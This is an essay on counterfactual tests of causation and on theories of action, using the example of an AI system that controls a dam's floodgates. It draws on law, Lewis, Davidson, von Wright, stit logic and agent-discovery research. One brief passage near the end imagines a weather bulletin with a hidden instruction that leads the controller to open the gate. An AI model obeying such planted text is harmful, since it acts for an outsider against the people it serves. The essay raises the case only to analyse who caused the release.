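# Counterfactual tests for telling an AI system's effects from natural processes

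## What does it mean to say that an AI system, and not nature, brought something about?

A counterfactual test judges whether one thing caused another by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. When that suspected cause is an AI system, the comparison is meant to separate the system's effects from those of natural processes, such as weather, decay or a random hardware fault, that would have happened anyway. David Hume offered the idea in the eighteenth century as one of two accounts of causation. Courts in the English-speaking world use a version of it to decide who pays for an injury, and philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have built formal theories on it since the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) summarises the philosophers' version as the view that a causal claim gets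 its meaning from a conditional of the form "If A had not occurred, C would not have occurred".

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam above a town that floods when the river rises past 5.0 m. The river stands at 3.0 m. A storm adds 1.5 m, and then the system opens a gate, which adds another 1.0 m. The river reaches 5.5 m and the town floods. Did the AI system cause the flood, or did the storm?

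An event is something that happens at a particular place and time, such as the cloudburst or the opening of the gate. An action is behaviour that is the agent's own doing, rather than something that happens to it or around it. If the system commanded the gate to open, the opening is at least a candidate for an action. If the gate fell open because a corroded cable snapped, the opening is not an action, even though the same water goes downstream. A natural process is a course of events that no agent under examination chooses or guides, such as the storm or the cable's corrosion. The outcome is the state or event whose origin is in question, and its description must be precise enough to show whether it occurred. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different, for instance that the river would have peaked at 4.5 m had the gate been shut.

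Under the but-for test, an action is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in both tort and criminal law, and traces its appeal to people's concern with whether the defendant made a difference. The release meets this test, since without it the river would have reached only 4.5 m and the town would have stayed dry. The storm also meets it, since without the storm the river would have reached only 4.0 m. The system and the storm therefore both caused the flood, and the test cannot support the claim that the system, and not nature, caused it. If the storm had added 2.5 m, the town would have flooded even with the gate shut, and the release would not have been a but-for cause.

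Lawyers often use the counterfactual test to diagnose causation without saying what causation is. A second *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the legal philosopher John Gardner's website, compares this to a doctor using a pattern of spots to diagnose an illness. Lawyers are right to be cautious, because the test gives wrong answers in some well-known cases, such as when two fires reach a house together and either alone would have burned it down.

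Knowing what a system was trying to do is no substitute for comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg gives an example in Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024). A small child in a supermarket puts things into the basket, clearly meaning to help, but the shopping might well have gone faster without the child. We can judge the child's intention by watching, but to judge whether the child helped, we have to consider how the shopping would have gone otherwise. Similarly, a log showing that the system opened the gate to protect the dam wall is evidence of its aim, but not of where the river would otherwise have been.

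### Four questions inside one

"Did the AI do it?" combines at least four questions, which call for different kinds of evidence. The first is whether opening the gate was the system's action, which depends on commands, software and cables. The second is whether opening the gate made a difference to the flood, which is a question of hydrology. The third is how large a part it played, which is not simple even with exact figures. The release supplied 1.0 m of a 2.5 m rise, or 40 per cent, but without it there would have been none of the 0.5 m of water above the flood level. The same is true of the storm. The fourth is whether the system, or somebody behind it, should answer for the flood, which is a question about duties and blame that water-level measurements cannot settle.

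A similar dispute has already arisen over human dam operators. In January 2011, after record rainfall in Queensland, floods struck Brisbane, downstream of the Wivenhoe Dam. According to *Wivenhoe Dam* (2020), a page by Omni Bridgeway, the company that funded the flood victims' lawsuit, a commission of inquiry found that the operators had not taken account of rainfall forecasts when their manual required it. The commission did not identify what difference using the forecasts would have made, so it made no finding that the lapse affected the flooding.

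The victims' lawyers supplied the missing counterfactual by claiming that negligent operation of the dam created a flood "much worse" than competent operation would have, as Maurice Blackburn's *Appeal update* reports. Their expert simulated other ways of running the dam, using different starting assumptions. Maurice Blackburn recounts that one simulation kept the flood operations centre open throughout, while two others took its closure as given. The trial judge found the defendants liable for about $800 million. *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* (2021) reports that the appeal court reversed the decision in September 2021, and Green Career's *Court rejects dam appeal* reports that the victims then lost in the High Court. Part of the argument on appeal was about what the manual required of the engineers rather than what the river would have done.

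The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military AI, takes three senses of it from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI. Causal responsibility concerns which event made another happen, moral responsibility concerns who is answerable for it, and legal responsibility concerns who is or will be liable for it. The storm has only causal responsibility, which implies no judgement about blame or liability. Honoré (1998), in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, gives the example of a short-circuit that starts a fire. It is responsible for the fire only in the weak sense in which any cause is responsible for its consequences, and nobody can call it to account.

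*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) places AI systems, for now, closer to natural processes than to people. In its framework, they are neither legal persons nor moral agents, so they can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. The paper also holds that causal responsibility is necessary for both moral responsibility and legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024), on AI in safety-critical systems, agrees about moral responsibility but notes that the law can hold people vicariously responsible even if they made no causal contribution, as employers are for their employees.

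The conflict is smaller than it seems, because in the vicarious cases something still caused the harm, though it need not be the person who pays. The *Causation in the Law* on Gardner's site extends the point to things, since the law sometimes holds people responsible for what a machine they own or supervise has caused. So the causal question about the dam's controller still matters even if the controller can never be sued or blamed, because someone else's liability may depend on the answer. What else is needed to make anyone answerable, such as foresight, is a separate question.

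### The outcome needs a description

The but-for test can give different results for different descriptions of the same flood. Suppose the rain continues after noon and would have raised the river to 5.2 m by evening even with the gate shut. The town would then have flooded that day whatever the system did, so the release fails the test if the outcome is "the town flooded". If the outcome is "the town flooded by 0.5 m at noon", the release passes, because with the gate shut the river would have been at 4.5 m at noon and the streets would have been dry.

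Always using the fullest description available is a flawed way to settle this, because a sufficiently full description turns almost everything into a cause. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft of criminal law, takes roughly this approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has a court consider whether the act was necessary to the harm "where, when, and in the manner" it occurred.

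In *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), David Lewis calls an event fragile if a small change in when or how it happened would have made it a different event. Suppose a man eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The food slows the poison, so he dies slightly later and slightly differently than he would have on an empty stomach. If his death is extremely fragile, the dinner is one of its causes, a conclusion Lewis rejects as plainly wrong in any ordinary context. By the same standard, a fallen branch that delayed a river's peak by ten seconds would be a cause of the flood.

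Lewis does not think there is a correct degree of fragility. People say that a concert should have been postponed until the singer recovered, or that it should have been cancelled and another one scheduled later, and they mean the same thing by both. "The concert" has stricter and looser readings, and nobody has chosen between them. McDonnell (2015), in *Events and Their Counterparts*, builds this flexibility into a theory in which causal verdicts vary with context because the standard for "the same event" does. That seems right as an account of how people talk, but it is harder for an investigator to use, because an investigator has to give one answer.

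Counterfactual tests can also give odd results about timing, which matters for dams in particular. In *Event-causation*, Bennett (1987) imagines a forest that would have caught fire in May if heavy rain in April had not soaked it. Lightning sets it alight in June instead. If the date is essential to the fire, then *that* fire would not have occurred without the April rain, so the rain caused the forest fire. Nobody believes this. Bennett argues that people count things that hasten an event as its causes, but very seldom things that delay it. On his account, to cause a fire is to make something burn at a certain time "rather than later or never". He allows that something that delays an event can sometimes cause it. For example, a massage might dislodge a blood clot that was about to kill the patient, but also start another chain of events that kills him two hours later.

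Suppose the dam's controller holds water back in the morning, so that a flood due at noon arrives at six. If a flood at a different hour is a different flood, then the controller caused the one at six. Such a system is mainly for holding water back, so a test without Bennett's asymmetry between hastening and delaying would count it as a cause of every flood it postponed but did not prevent.

Formal methods have the same problem. A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others, and whoever builds one for the dam has to decide whether to represent the flood as a yes-or-no variable, a depth, or a depth at each hour. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl set out a formal definition of actual cause in *Causes and Explanations*, where they concede that the model's level of detail can change what counts as a cause and that the choice of model is ultimately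 subjective. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes that modellers should therefore justify the model they pick.

"Subjective" is probably too pessimistic for the dam. Stecher and Baumgärtner (2024), in *Quantifying agents' causal responsibility in dynamical systems*, require the analyst to specify a range of states and a point in time before measuring anyone's part in the result. They also repeat a concern from climate science that the temperature threshold used to define a heatwave may be largely arbitrary. The 5.0 m line is not arbitrary, because it is where water enters the town. Whether noon matters depends on whether six more hours would have let people move out. People can state and dispute these reasons. It would be arbitrary to choose the description after seeing which one clears the system.

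### Before the gate opens and after the flood

Statisticians distinguish questions about the effects of causes, such as what opening a gate would do to a river, from questions about the causes of effects, such as whether opening the gate flooded a town. John Stuart Mill drew this distinction in 1843 and warned that the causes of effects are much harder to study. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) says his warning has largely gone unheeded.

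Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, use a lawsuit to distinguish whether something can cause an effect from whether it did so in a particular case. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court held that they had not shown that the three lower doses can cause diabetes, left the question open for the 80 mg dose, and found that neither of the two test plaintiffs had proved that Lipitor caused her diabetes.

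A woman deciding whether to take the drug needs two forecasts, one with it and one without, and good data on other patients can in principle supply both. A woman who took the drug and developed diabetes already knows both of those facts, but not whether the drug caused the diabetes. Dawid and Musio argue that the first problem can be solved without counterfactuals but the second cannot, and that using them makes the second answer partly arbitrary. Further information can reduce this arbitrariness but not, in general, remove it.

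This is hard to see in the dam example, because the arithmetic is exact and the same figure of 4.5 m applies in both the morning and the evening. Calculations for real rivers are less exact, and even the morning's problem is easy to get wrong. Operators tend to release water in the worst storms, so the records will show floods following releases partly because both follow heavy rain. A simple comparison of days with and without releases would therefore attribute some of the rain's effect to the gate. Dawid and Musio describe the same confounding when doctors give one treatment mainly to their sicker patients.

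An accident investigator, as courts usually do, has to explain something that has already happened. How far back the investigation goes depends on its purpose. Honoré lists several things one might properly name as the cause of a road victim's disability, including the medical condition, the driver's misjudgement and the shortage of funds that left the road in disrepair, and sees no factual error in choosing any of them. The greater danger for the investigator is false confidence. Gerstenberg warns in the interview with Stanford HAI that a jury may believe a single vivid simulation of what would have happened, even though the lawyers who presented it could have built a hundred with different endings.

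When the system decides whether to open the gate, it has to predict what the river will do in each case. A designer who wants the system to limit its own effects has to combine this prediction with a test of causation. For example, an instruction to keep the river below 5.0 m differs from an instruction not to cause a flood. In a storm that adds 2.5 m, the first requires the system to hold back enough water to offset the rain, perhaps at some risk to the dam wall. Under the but-for test, the system satisfies the second if it leaves the gate shut and the town floods anyway. To follow the second instruction, the system also has to estimate, from a forecast made before any flood, where the river would stand without its own action.

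## What separates doing something from something merely happening?

To estimate what the river's level would be if the system had not acted, one has to know which events are its actions. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem using arm movements rather than gate movements. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left when you subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it.

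Wittgenstein asked what is left over if you subtract the fact that your arm goes up from the fact that you raise it. One old answer is an act of will, which moves the arm. Gilbert Ryle objected that willing is either something the person does or it isn't. If it is, it needs its own act of will, and so on without end. If it isn't, it is hard to see how adding it turns a movement into an action. Another response is to reject the subtraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that Wittgenstein's question, as commonly read, assumes an "additive" view, on which an action is a bodily movement plus some further ingredient.

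### One movement under several descriptions

In G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man moves the handle of a pump up and down. He is pumping water, contracting certain muscles and tapping out a rhythm. If the water is poisoned, he is also poisoning the people in the house. All of these describe the same movements, but he may be doing only the first intentionally. To find out which he is doing intentionally, Anscombe asks him "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason. He can say why he is pumping, but if asked why he is tapping out that rhythm, he may reply that he didn't know he was.

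Donald Davidson's essay "Agency", first published in 1971 and collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), distinguishes three ways a man might spill his coffee. He may mean to spill it, he may mean to spill what is in his cup but think it is tea, or somebody may jiggle his hand. He can correctly be said to have spilled the coffee in each case, but in the third the spilling is not his action. In the second, he did not intentionally spill coffee, but he did intentionally spill the contents of his cup, and that was the same event. Davidson concludes that a person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under at least one description.

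This account handles mistakes well. Nobody can intentionally misread a sign, but a misreading is still an action, because the reader meant to read. A naval officer who fires a torpedo at what he takes to be the *Tirpitz*, and hits the *Bismarck*, has sunk the *Bismarck*. He would also have sunk it if he had pressed the firing button thinking it would call a steward. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have gone down, but he would not have sunk it. Likewise, opening the dam's spillway is a human operator's action if she pulls the lever believing that it feeds an irrigation channel, but not if she faints and falls on it. Whether a control program can have intentions under any description is a separate problem.

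Davidson found the result disappointing. It picks out the right events, but only by using the notion of intention, which he thought was more obscure than the agency it was supposed to explain.

### How far a deed reaches

If a man moves his finger to flick a switch, and the light alerts a prowler, then the man has alerted the prowler, even if he did not know anyone was there. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because a speaker can stretch the description of an act to include its consequences or shrink it to the finger movement alone. Davidson noticed that the effect applies only to agents. If Jones swings a bat and the ball breaks a window, then Jones broke the window, but people do not say that the bat broke it.

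Davidson thought that when we describe an action by its effects, only the description grows, whereas Feinberg wrote as though the action itself grew to include them. In Davidson's example, a queen moves her hand, which pours poison into the king's ear, and the poison kills him. If moving her hand and killing the king were two actions, we would expect her to have something more to do after moving her hand, but only the poison still has to take effect. So the killing is the movement of her hand, described by what it caused, and it took no longer than the movement did. This has an odd consequence for slow effects. If an operator opens a gate at dawn and this floods a town at noon, she finished her part at dawn, yet it seems wrong to say at breakfast that she has already flooded the town. Davidson later abandoned his original answer about when such actions take place, but he continued to defend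 the view that there is only one action.

Davidson summed up the view in a sentence: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." In a 1979 note he conceded that the sentence is misleading out of context, since moving the earth sounds like more than moving one's body. In the dam example, if Davidson is right, everything beyond the operator's hand is nature's work, including the metre of water she released, and some of it is also what she did. Her deeds and nature's workings would then not be two separate sets of events for an investigator to sort.

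Davidson holds that an agent causes whatever her actions cause, so a woman who opens a gate has flooded the town only if opening the gate caused the flood. The theory of action settles whether she acted at all, but it doesn't make it any easier to determine what her action caused. The question is harder still when the effect depends on what another person does. If Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford, nobody will say that Jones shot Clifford, and Davidson leaves open whether Jones killed Clifford.

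### The climber and the driver

Davidson had another idea that might answer Wittgenstein more fully. In 1963 he argued that a person's reasons for an action are among its causes, and that these reasons consist of a desire for something and a belief that the action would help bring it about. One might then say that raising an arm differs from the arm merely going up because it has the right kind of causal history.

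It is hard to say what the right kind of causal chain is. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man's desire for this death caused it, but he hardly killed his enemy intentionally. David Armstrong proposed that the events must roughly follow the agent's plan, and this man had planned to kill his enemy with the bullet. Davidson was unsure whether this solved even the pig case, and he thought that a second case defeated it. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and belief would have been his reasons for letting go, and they caused him to let go, yet he never chose to do it. The chain goes wrong inside the climber, before anything has happened in the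 world that could depart from a plan. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the reasons for it.

Philosophers call these deviant causal chains. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that the examples are troubling because the person in them lacks control. The climber loses his grip, and nobody can steer a herd of wild pigs. He therefore recommends Harry Frankfurt's alternative from *The Problem of Action* (1978), which depends on what happens during a movement instead of what came before it. For Frankfurt, a movement is an action if it is under the person's guidance while it occurs.

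For Frankfurt, behaviour is purposive when some mechanism stands ready to compensate for forces that would otherwise throw it off course. A sleeper's breathing would presumably qualify, since it speeds up or slows down as the body needs. Purposive behaviour is an action only if the person guides it, rather than some mechanism inside him with which he cannot be identified. He can guide something without adjusting it. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, although gravity alone is moving the car. He is still guiding it because he is prepared to intervene and able to do so. Di Nucci adds that guidance has to be passive in this way, because if guiding were itself something one did, the account would explain action by means of action.

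Frankfurt wanted an account of action that did not depend on higher mental faculties. A spider moving its legs to cross a table is doing something, but it is not if somebody is moving its legs with strings. He thought this was the same contrast as between a person raising an arm and having it jerked upwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the spider's activity between involuntary behaviour and intentional action.

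The obvious gap is the phrase "the person's own", because the definition of purposive behaviour does not explain when a correcting mechanism belongs to the agent and when it is merely located in him. Di Nucci admits that he has no full theory to replace the causal one. He also admits that people's intuitions about control do not prove that control belongs in the philosophical definition, since a causal theory might be able to accommodate them in some other way. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticises the versions of the guidance theory that philosophers have proposed so far and prefers Anscombe's approach.

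Gravity alone moves the coasting driver's car, yet the driver is guiding it. By the same reasoning, an operator who watches the river, is content with its level and keeps a hand near the lever may be guiding the flow through her gates, although the water is only running downhill. An investigator who finds that nature supplied all the force must therefore still ask whether an agent was in charge. The operator guides only what she can correct, which includes the release but not the rain.

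### The agent as a cause

Some philosophers think that all of these accounts leave out the agent. Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and Roderick Chisholm in the twentieth defended agent causation, the view that when a person acts, the cause is the person and not some earlier event such as the onset of a desire. Part of its appeal is that it seems to avoid a dilemma about free action. If earlier events determined what I did, they seem to have produced it instead of me, but if nothing determined it, it seems to have happened by chance. Agent causation offers a third possibility, in which the action is neither determined nor random because I controlled it.

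The main objection to agent causation is a dilemma in Davidson's "Agency". It concerns basic actions, which a person does not perform by doing anything else, such as moving a finger. The person's causing of the movement either is a further event or isn't. If it is a further event and an action, then moving the finger was not the basic action after all. If it is a further event but not an action, then the theory explains doing by means of a causing that is not a doing, which is more mysterious than what we started with. If there is no further event, then "she caused the movement" tells us nothing that "she moved her finger" did not. In Davidson's comparison, when a brick breaks a window, we can expand the story into two events, the brick's flight and the breaking, and look for a law that connects them, but we can't do this with agent causation.

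A defender of agent causation can accept that there is no further event and say that agency is simply basic. I don't think the dilemma refutes this view, but it does show that an investigator could do little with it. Logs and water gauges would show the same readings whether the agent or an event in the agent was the cause.

### Interfering with the course of nature

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright approached the problem by considering what would have happened without the agent. *Act and Ability*, the third chapter of his *Norm and Action* (1963), describes acting as in a sense interfering with "the course of nature". On his view, an act is the bringing about of a change, not the change itself, and it occurs only if the change would not have come about "of itself". If a spring pulls a door open whenever it shuts, nobody can open that door, though somebody could close it and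 hold it closed.

He separates an act's result from its consequences. The result is the change that must occur for the act to count as that act. Someone has opened a window only if the window is open, at least briefly. If the room then cools, that is a consequence, and it depends on the weather outside. For the operator who opens a gate, the open gate is the result, and the higher river and the flood are consequences. But the distinction depends on how we describe the act. If we describe the operator's act as flooding a town, the flooded town is its result.

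Let *p* be any state of affairs, such as the streets being under water, and let ¬*p* be its absence. Von Wright writes *p*T¬*p* for a change from *p* to ¬*p*, and puts *d* in front when an agent makes the change. There are four possibilities between one occasion and the next, including the two in which nothing changes, so there are four elementary acts.

| Act | Before | After | Without the agent | With *p* as "the streets are under water" |
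|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing, *d*(¬*p*T*p*) | ¬*p* | *p* | ¬*p* | Releasing water onto a town that would have stayed dry |
| Destroying, *d*(*p*T¬*p*) | *p* | ¬*p* | *p* | Shutting a gate to drain streets that would have stayed flooded |
| Preserving, *d*(*p*T*p*) | *p* | *p* | ¬*p* | Holding a gate open to keep streets flooded that would have drained |
| Suppressing, *d*(¬*p*T¬*p*) | ¬*p* | ¬*p* | *p* | Holding back a storm's water to keep the streets dry |

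When someone preserves or suppresses a state, the world looks the same afterwards as it did before. Suppose a door is open at nine and still open at ten. Somebody may have been holding it against a spring, or there may have been no spring and nobody holding it. Photographs taken at nine and ten would be identical in the two cases, because the difference lies in what the door would have done by itself. Similarly, if a town is dry on both Monday and Tuesday, the dam's operator may have prevented a flood, or there may have been no storm.

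A comparison of before and after can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose a river stands at 3.0 m and a storm adds 2.5 m, while the operator holds back 1.0 m of the river's ordinary flow. The gauge shows a rise from 3.0 m to 4.5 m. Judging by those readings alone, someone would conclude that she raised the river by 1.5 m, when in fact she kept it 1.0 m below the 5.5 m it would otherwise have reached, and kept it out of the town. Because the river never reached 5.5 m, no gauge recorded that level, and somebody has to calculate it from the rainfall and the flow. Claims that someone produced or destroyed something need such a figure too, since a dry town can flood without anyone's help, but in those cases the change at least prompts someone to ask what caused it.

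In *The Logic of Action*, the next chapter, von Wright points out that nobody can perform two of the four acts on the same state at the same time. An agent can destroy but not preserve a state that would have lasted by itself, and can preserve but not destroy one that would have ended by itself. The available acts therefore depend on what would happen without the agent. If a storm is going to flood the town whatever the operator does with her gate, opening the gate does not count as producing the flood, though it may produce an extra metre of water. Nobody can produce or prevent most states of the weather, so the operator neither brings on the storm nor refrains from stopping it.

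Von Wright's treatment of other agents is harder to accept. In his view, a man who fires at another at the very moment the victim dies of a stroke has not killed him. But if two men fire at the same time, and either shot would have been enough, each of them has killed the victim. In both cases the victim would have died without the first gunman, but the verdict differs because "of itself" means independently of any agent. By this rule, an operator who releases enough water to flood the town has not flooded it if an equally sufficient storm hits at the same time, but has if another dam releases enough water at the same time. This may be reasonable in a book about norms, since norms are addressed to agents and storms cannot obey them. As an account of what causes what, it needs a further reason for treating the two cases differently.

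Davidson listed *Norm and Action* among the works that treat agency as a matter of causing something. If von Wright was trying to explain agency by the phrase "bringing about", the dilemma about agent causation applies to him. It does not affect his condition on nature, because that condition concerns the door and its spring, not any inner link between a person and a movement. The condition cannot define action, since it refers to what happens independently of an agent and so already relies on the notion of an agent. It is more useful for finding out what an agent's presence changed, once we have identified the agents by other means.

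### Seeing to it that the town floods

The condition on nature assumes a definite answer to what would have happened otherwise, but sometimes several futures are open at the moment of choice and no answer exists yet. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed in 1988 that sentences about agency have a standard form, "the agent sees to it that A", or "stit" for short. Logicians have since developed several versions. Belnap and Horty (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, study one that applies at the moment the agent chooses.

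The logic pictures time as a tree. At any moment one past lies behind and many possible histories branch ahead. An agent cannot normally pick a single history, because other agents and nature also affect which branch comes about. A choice only narrows the histories down to a group. The truth condition in *The deliberative stit* has two parts. At a given moment, an agent sees to it that A if:

- A is true in every history that passes through the moment and is compatible with the agent's choice, and
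- A is false in at least one other history that passes through the moment.

The first condition requires that the agent's choice guarantee the result. The second excludes results that were already settled. Another version, named after the logician Brian Chellas, omits the second condition, so it counts every agent as always seeing to it that water runs downhill, because that happens whatever the agent chooses.

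In the original story of the dam, the storm comes before the system decides, and the river stands at 4.5 m. Opening the gate raises it to 5.5 m in every history, and leaving the gate shut keeps it at 4.5 m. If we treat the system as an agent, it sees to it that the town floods when it opens the gate.

If the system instead chooses before anyone knows whether the storm will come, opening the gate no longer guarantees a flood. With the gate open, the river will reach 5.5 m if the storm comes and 4.0 m if it doesn't. With the gate shut, it will reach 4.5 m or stay at 3.0 m. Because there is a history in which the gate is open and the streets stay dry, the system does not see to it that the town floods, even if the storm then arrives and the town does flood. This case differs from the previous one only in the order of events. The water behaves the same way, the release passes the but-for test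 in both cases, and the accordion effect applies equally to both.

Guaranteeing an outcome is stricter than causing it. A guarantee depends on what was in the agent's power at the moment of choice, while causation depends on how things turned out, including what the agent left to luck. The guarantee is too strict a test for accident investigators. If the cable jams in even one history, commanding the gate to open does not guarantee an open gate, let alone a flood. The condition also ignores probabilities, so a barely possible storm defeats the guarantee just as an almost certain one does.

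The logic can still express what was wrong with the early release, which made the town's safety depend on whether the storm came. The system does see to it that the river reaches at least 4.0 m. It also sees to it that the town floods *if* the storm comes, since that conditional is true in every history where the gate is open and false in the one where the gate is shut and the storm arrives.

Leaving the gate shut guarantees that the town stays dry, and that outcome was not already settled, so on Belnap and Horty's account the system sees to it that the town stays dry even if no storm ever comes. Von Wright would not count this as suppressing a flood, because no flood was on the way. Belnap and Horty's account therefore supports an operator who claims credit for every dry day, but counting the floods she has actually held off requires von Wright's comparison and a record of the storms.

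## When does a machine's behaviour count as an action?

Suppose the gate at the dam opens on four nights, and each time another metre of water goes towards the town. On the first night, the control program calculates that the dam wall is under too much strain and sends the command to open. On the second, a random hardware fault flips one bit in the memory that holds the command, changing "shut" to "open". On the third, the program sends "shut", but a hydraulic valve has stuck and the gate opens anyway. On the fourth, the program reads a weather bulletin in which somebody has hidden an instruction to open the gate, and it sends the command.

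A water gauge in the town would record the same thing in every case. The stuck valve is the easiest case, because the gate moved against the program's command, much as it did when the corroded cable snapped. The others are harder, because nobody can apply Davidson's test of intention to a control program without first deciding whether a program can intend anything. Some computer scientists have tried to avoid this question by looking for a difference in behaviour.

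### Rewiring the gate

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is a rule that picks an action given the available information. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

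Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left.

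The procedure for finding agents pairs every variable with a mechanism, which determines how that variable depends on the others. A small model of the dam could have five variables: the rain, the reading on a rain gauge, the command to the gate, the river level, and a score that the designers built the controller to maximise. The score is 1 if the town stays dry and 0 if it floods. The command's mechanism is the controller's policy.

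1. The experimenter looks for influences by intervening on the model, holding everything fixed except two variables, varying one and watching the other. In a storm that adds 1.5 m, "shut" leaves the river at 4.5 m and "open" takes it to 5.5 m, so the controller sends "shut". Now swap the wires, so that "shut" opens the gate and "open" shuts it, and let the controller learn about the change. It will send "open" in storms. Its policy therefore depends on how commands affect the river. The rain gauge gives the same reading for the same rain, whatever happens downstream.
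2. The experimenter then finds out what the controller is adapting for. Fix the score at 1 whatever the river does, and the controller has no reason to respond to the swapped wires, so the river level matters to it only as a means. Reverse the scoring instead, so that a flood earns 1, and the controller changes its policy. That response doesn't depend on anything further downstream, because nothing comes after the score. It disappears if the experimenter disconnects the command from the gate.
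3. A variable whose mechanism adapts in this way is a decision, and the variable it adapts to for its own sake is a utility. The procedure therefore labels the command a decision and the score a utility. The gauge is neither, because its mechanism never adapted.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right structure, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must always choose the best available policy, and the experimenter must be able to change the mechanisms at will and let the agents learn of the changes. Such experiments are feasible in a simulator but hardly feasible at a working dam.

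The procedure classifies systems, but not everything that happens in an agent is its action. For a single release, we can ask whether the controller would have sent a different command if it had known that the wires were swapped. On the first night, it would have sent "shut", because with the wires swapped that command would have opened the gate. On the second night, the flipped bit would have produced "open" regardless. In the terms of *Discovering Agents*, the fault set the value of the command without changing the policy. On the third night, the command would have changed, but the valve would have stuck anyway.

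It matters which bit flipped. If the fault was in the stored river level, so that the program recorded a high river as low, the policy ran normally on a false reading. This is more like the naval officer who sank the wrong ship than the operator who fainted on the lever. If the fault was in the policy itself, all the later commands come from a rule that nobody designed or trained.

The planted text could also have caused the release in two ways. If the program obeys any sentence that says "send the open command", whatever it knows about the wiring, then it acted as a relay for whoever wrote the sentence. But suppose the sentence falsely reported a crack in the dam wall, and the program opened the gate to relieve the pressure. Had it known the wires were swapped, it would have sent "shut" instead, so the release was a decision based on false information, as when somebody lies to a human operator.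 Kenton and colleagues note that humans, too, can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others.

### Thermostats and frozen controllers

This test is so undemanding that thermostats might pass it. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether they do depends on what one counts as part of the system. If somebody replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room, an existing thermostat will not adapt, so on its own it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the replacement, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

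They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial, error and reward. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy is fixed once training ends. So the training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not.

The strict test gives an awkward result at the dam. If engineers trained the controller last year and then froze it, swapping the wires tonight would not change its commands, so even the first night's release would not count as an agent's action. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of result and consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. That seems to explain why the controller behaves as it does. But the controller has the same training history when a chip fails, so naming the training process as the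 agent does not distinguish the first night from the second. It is better to ask what command the controller would have sent if it had been trained on a gate with swapped wires. It would have sent "shut" on the first night and still "open" on the second.

A controller built on a language model complicates this further, because it might change its commands without any retraining if an operator told it about the wires in a message. One could call that either a new policy or the old policy with a new input.

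### Two ways to predict a gate

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a different test, which a frozen policy can pass. They compare two kinds of description of a system by how well each predicts its behaviour. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly do what serves it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

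P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished between predicting a thing's behaviour from its physics and predicting it by treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics does better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can play well just by reacting to the position. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description of that network than a mechanical one, which would be a huge list of numbers.

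Orseau and colleagues compared device and agent descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the previous move and on what was in the next cell. In the agent descriptions, the triangle was heading for a balloon and sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were over 900 to one in favour of an agent. When it moved randomly, it was rated 92 per cent likely to be a device, although neither kind of description predicted its moves well.

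On another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The researchers scored each description of the triangle by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the path, so lower is better. Describing the triangle as an agent that could change its goal scored 30, as a device 64, and as an agent with one fixed goal 92. Whether the path looks like an agent's or a device's therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer included. *Agents and Devices* acknowledges this and calls the resulting probability subjective.

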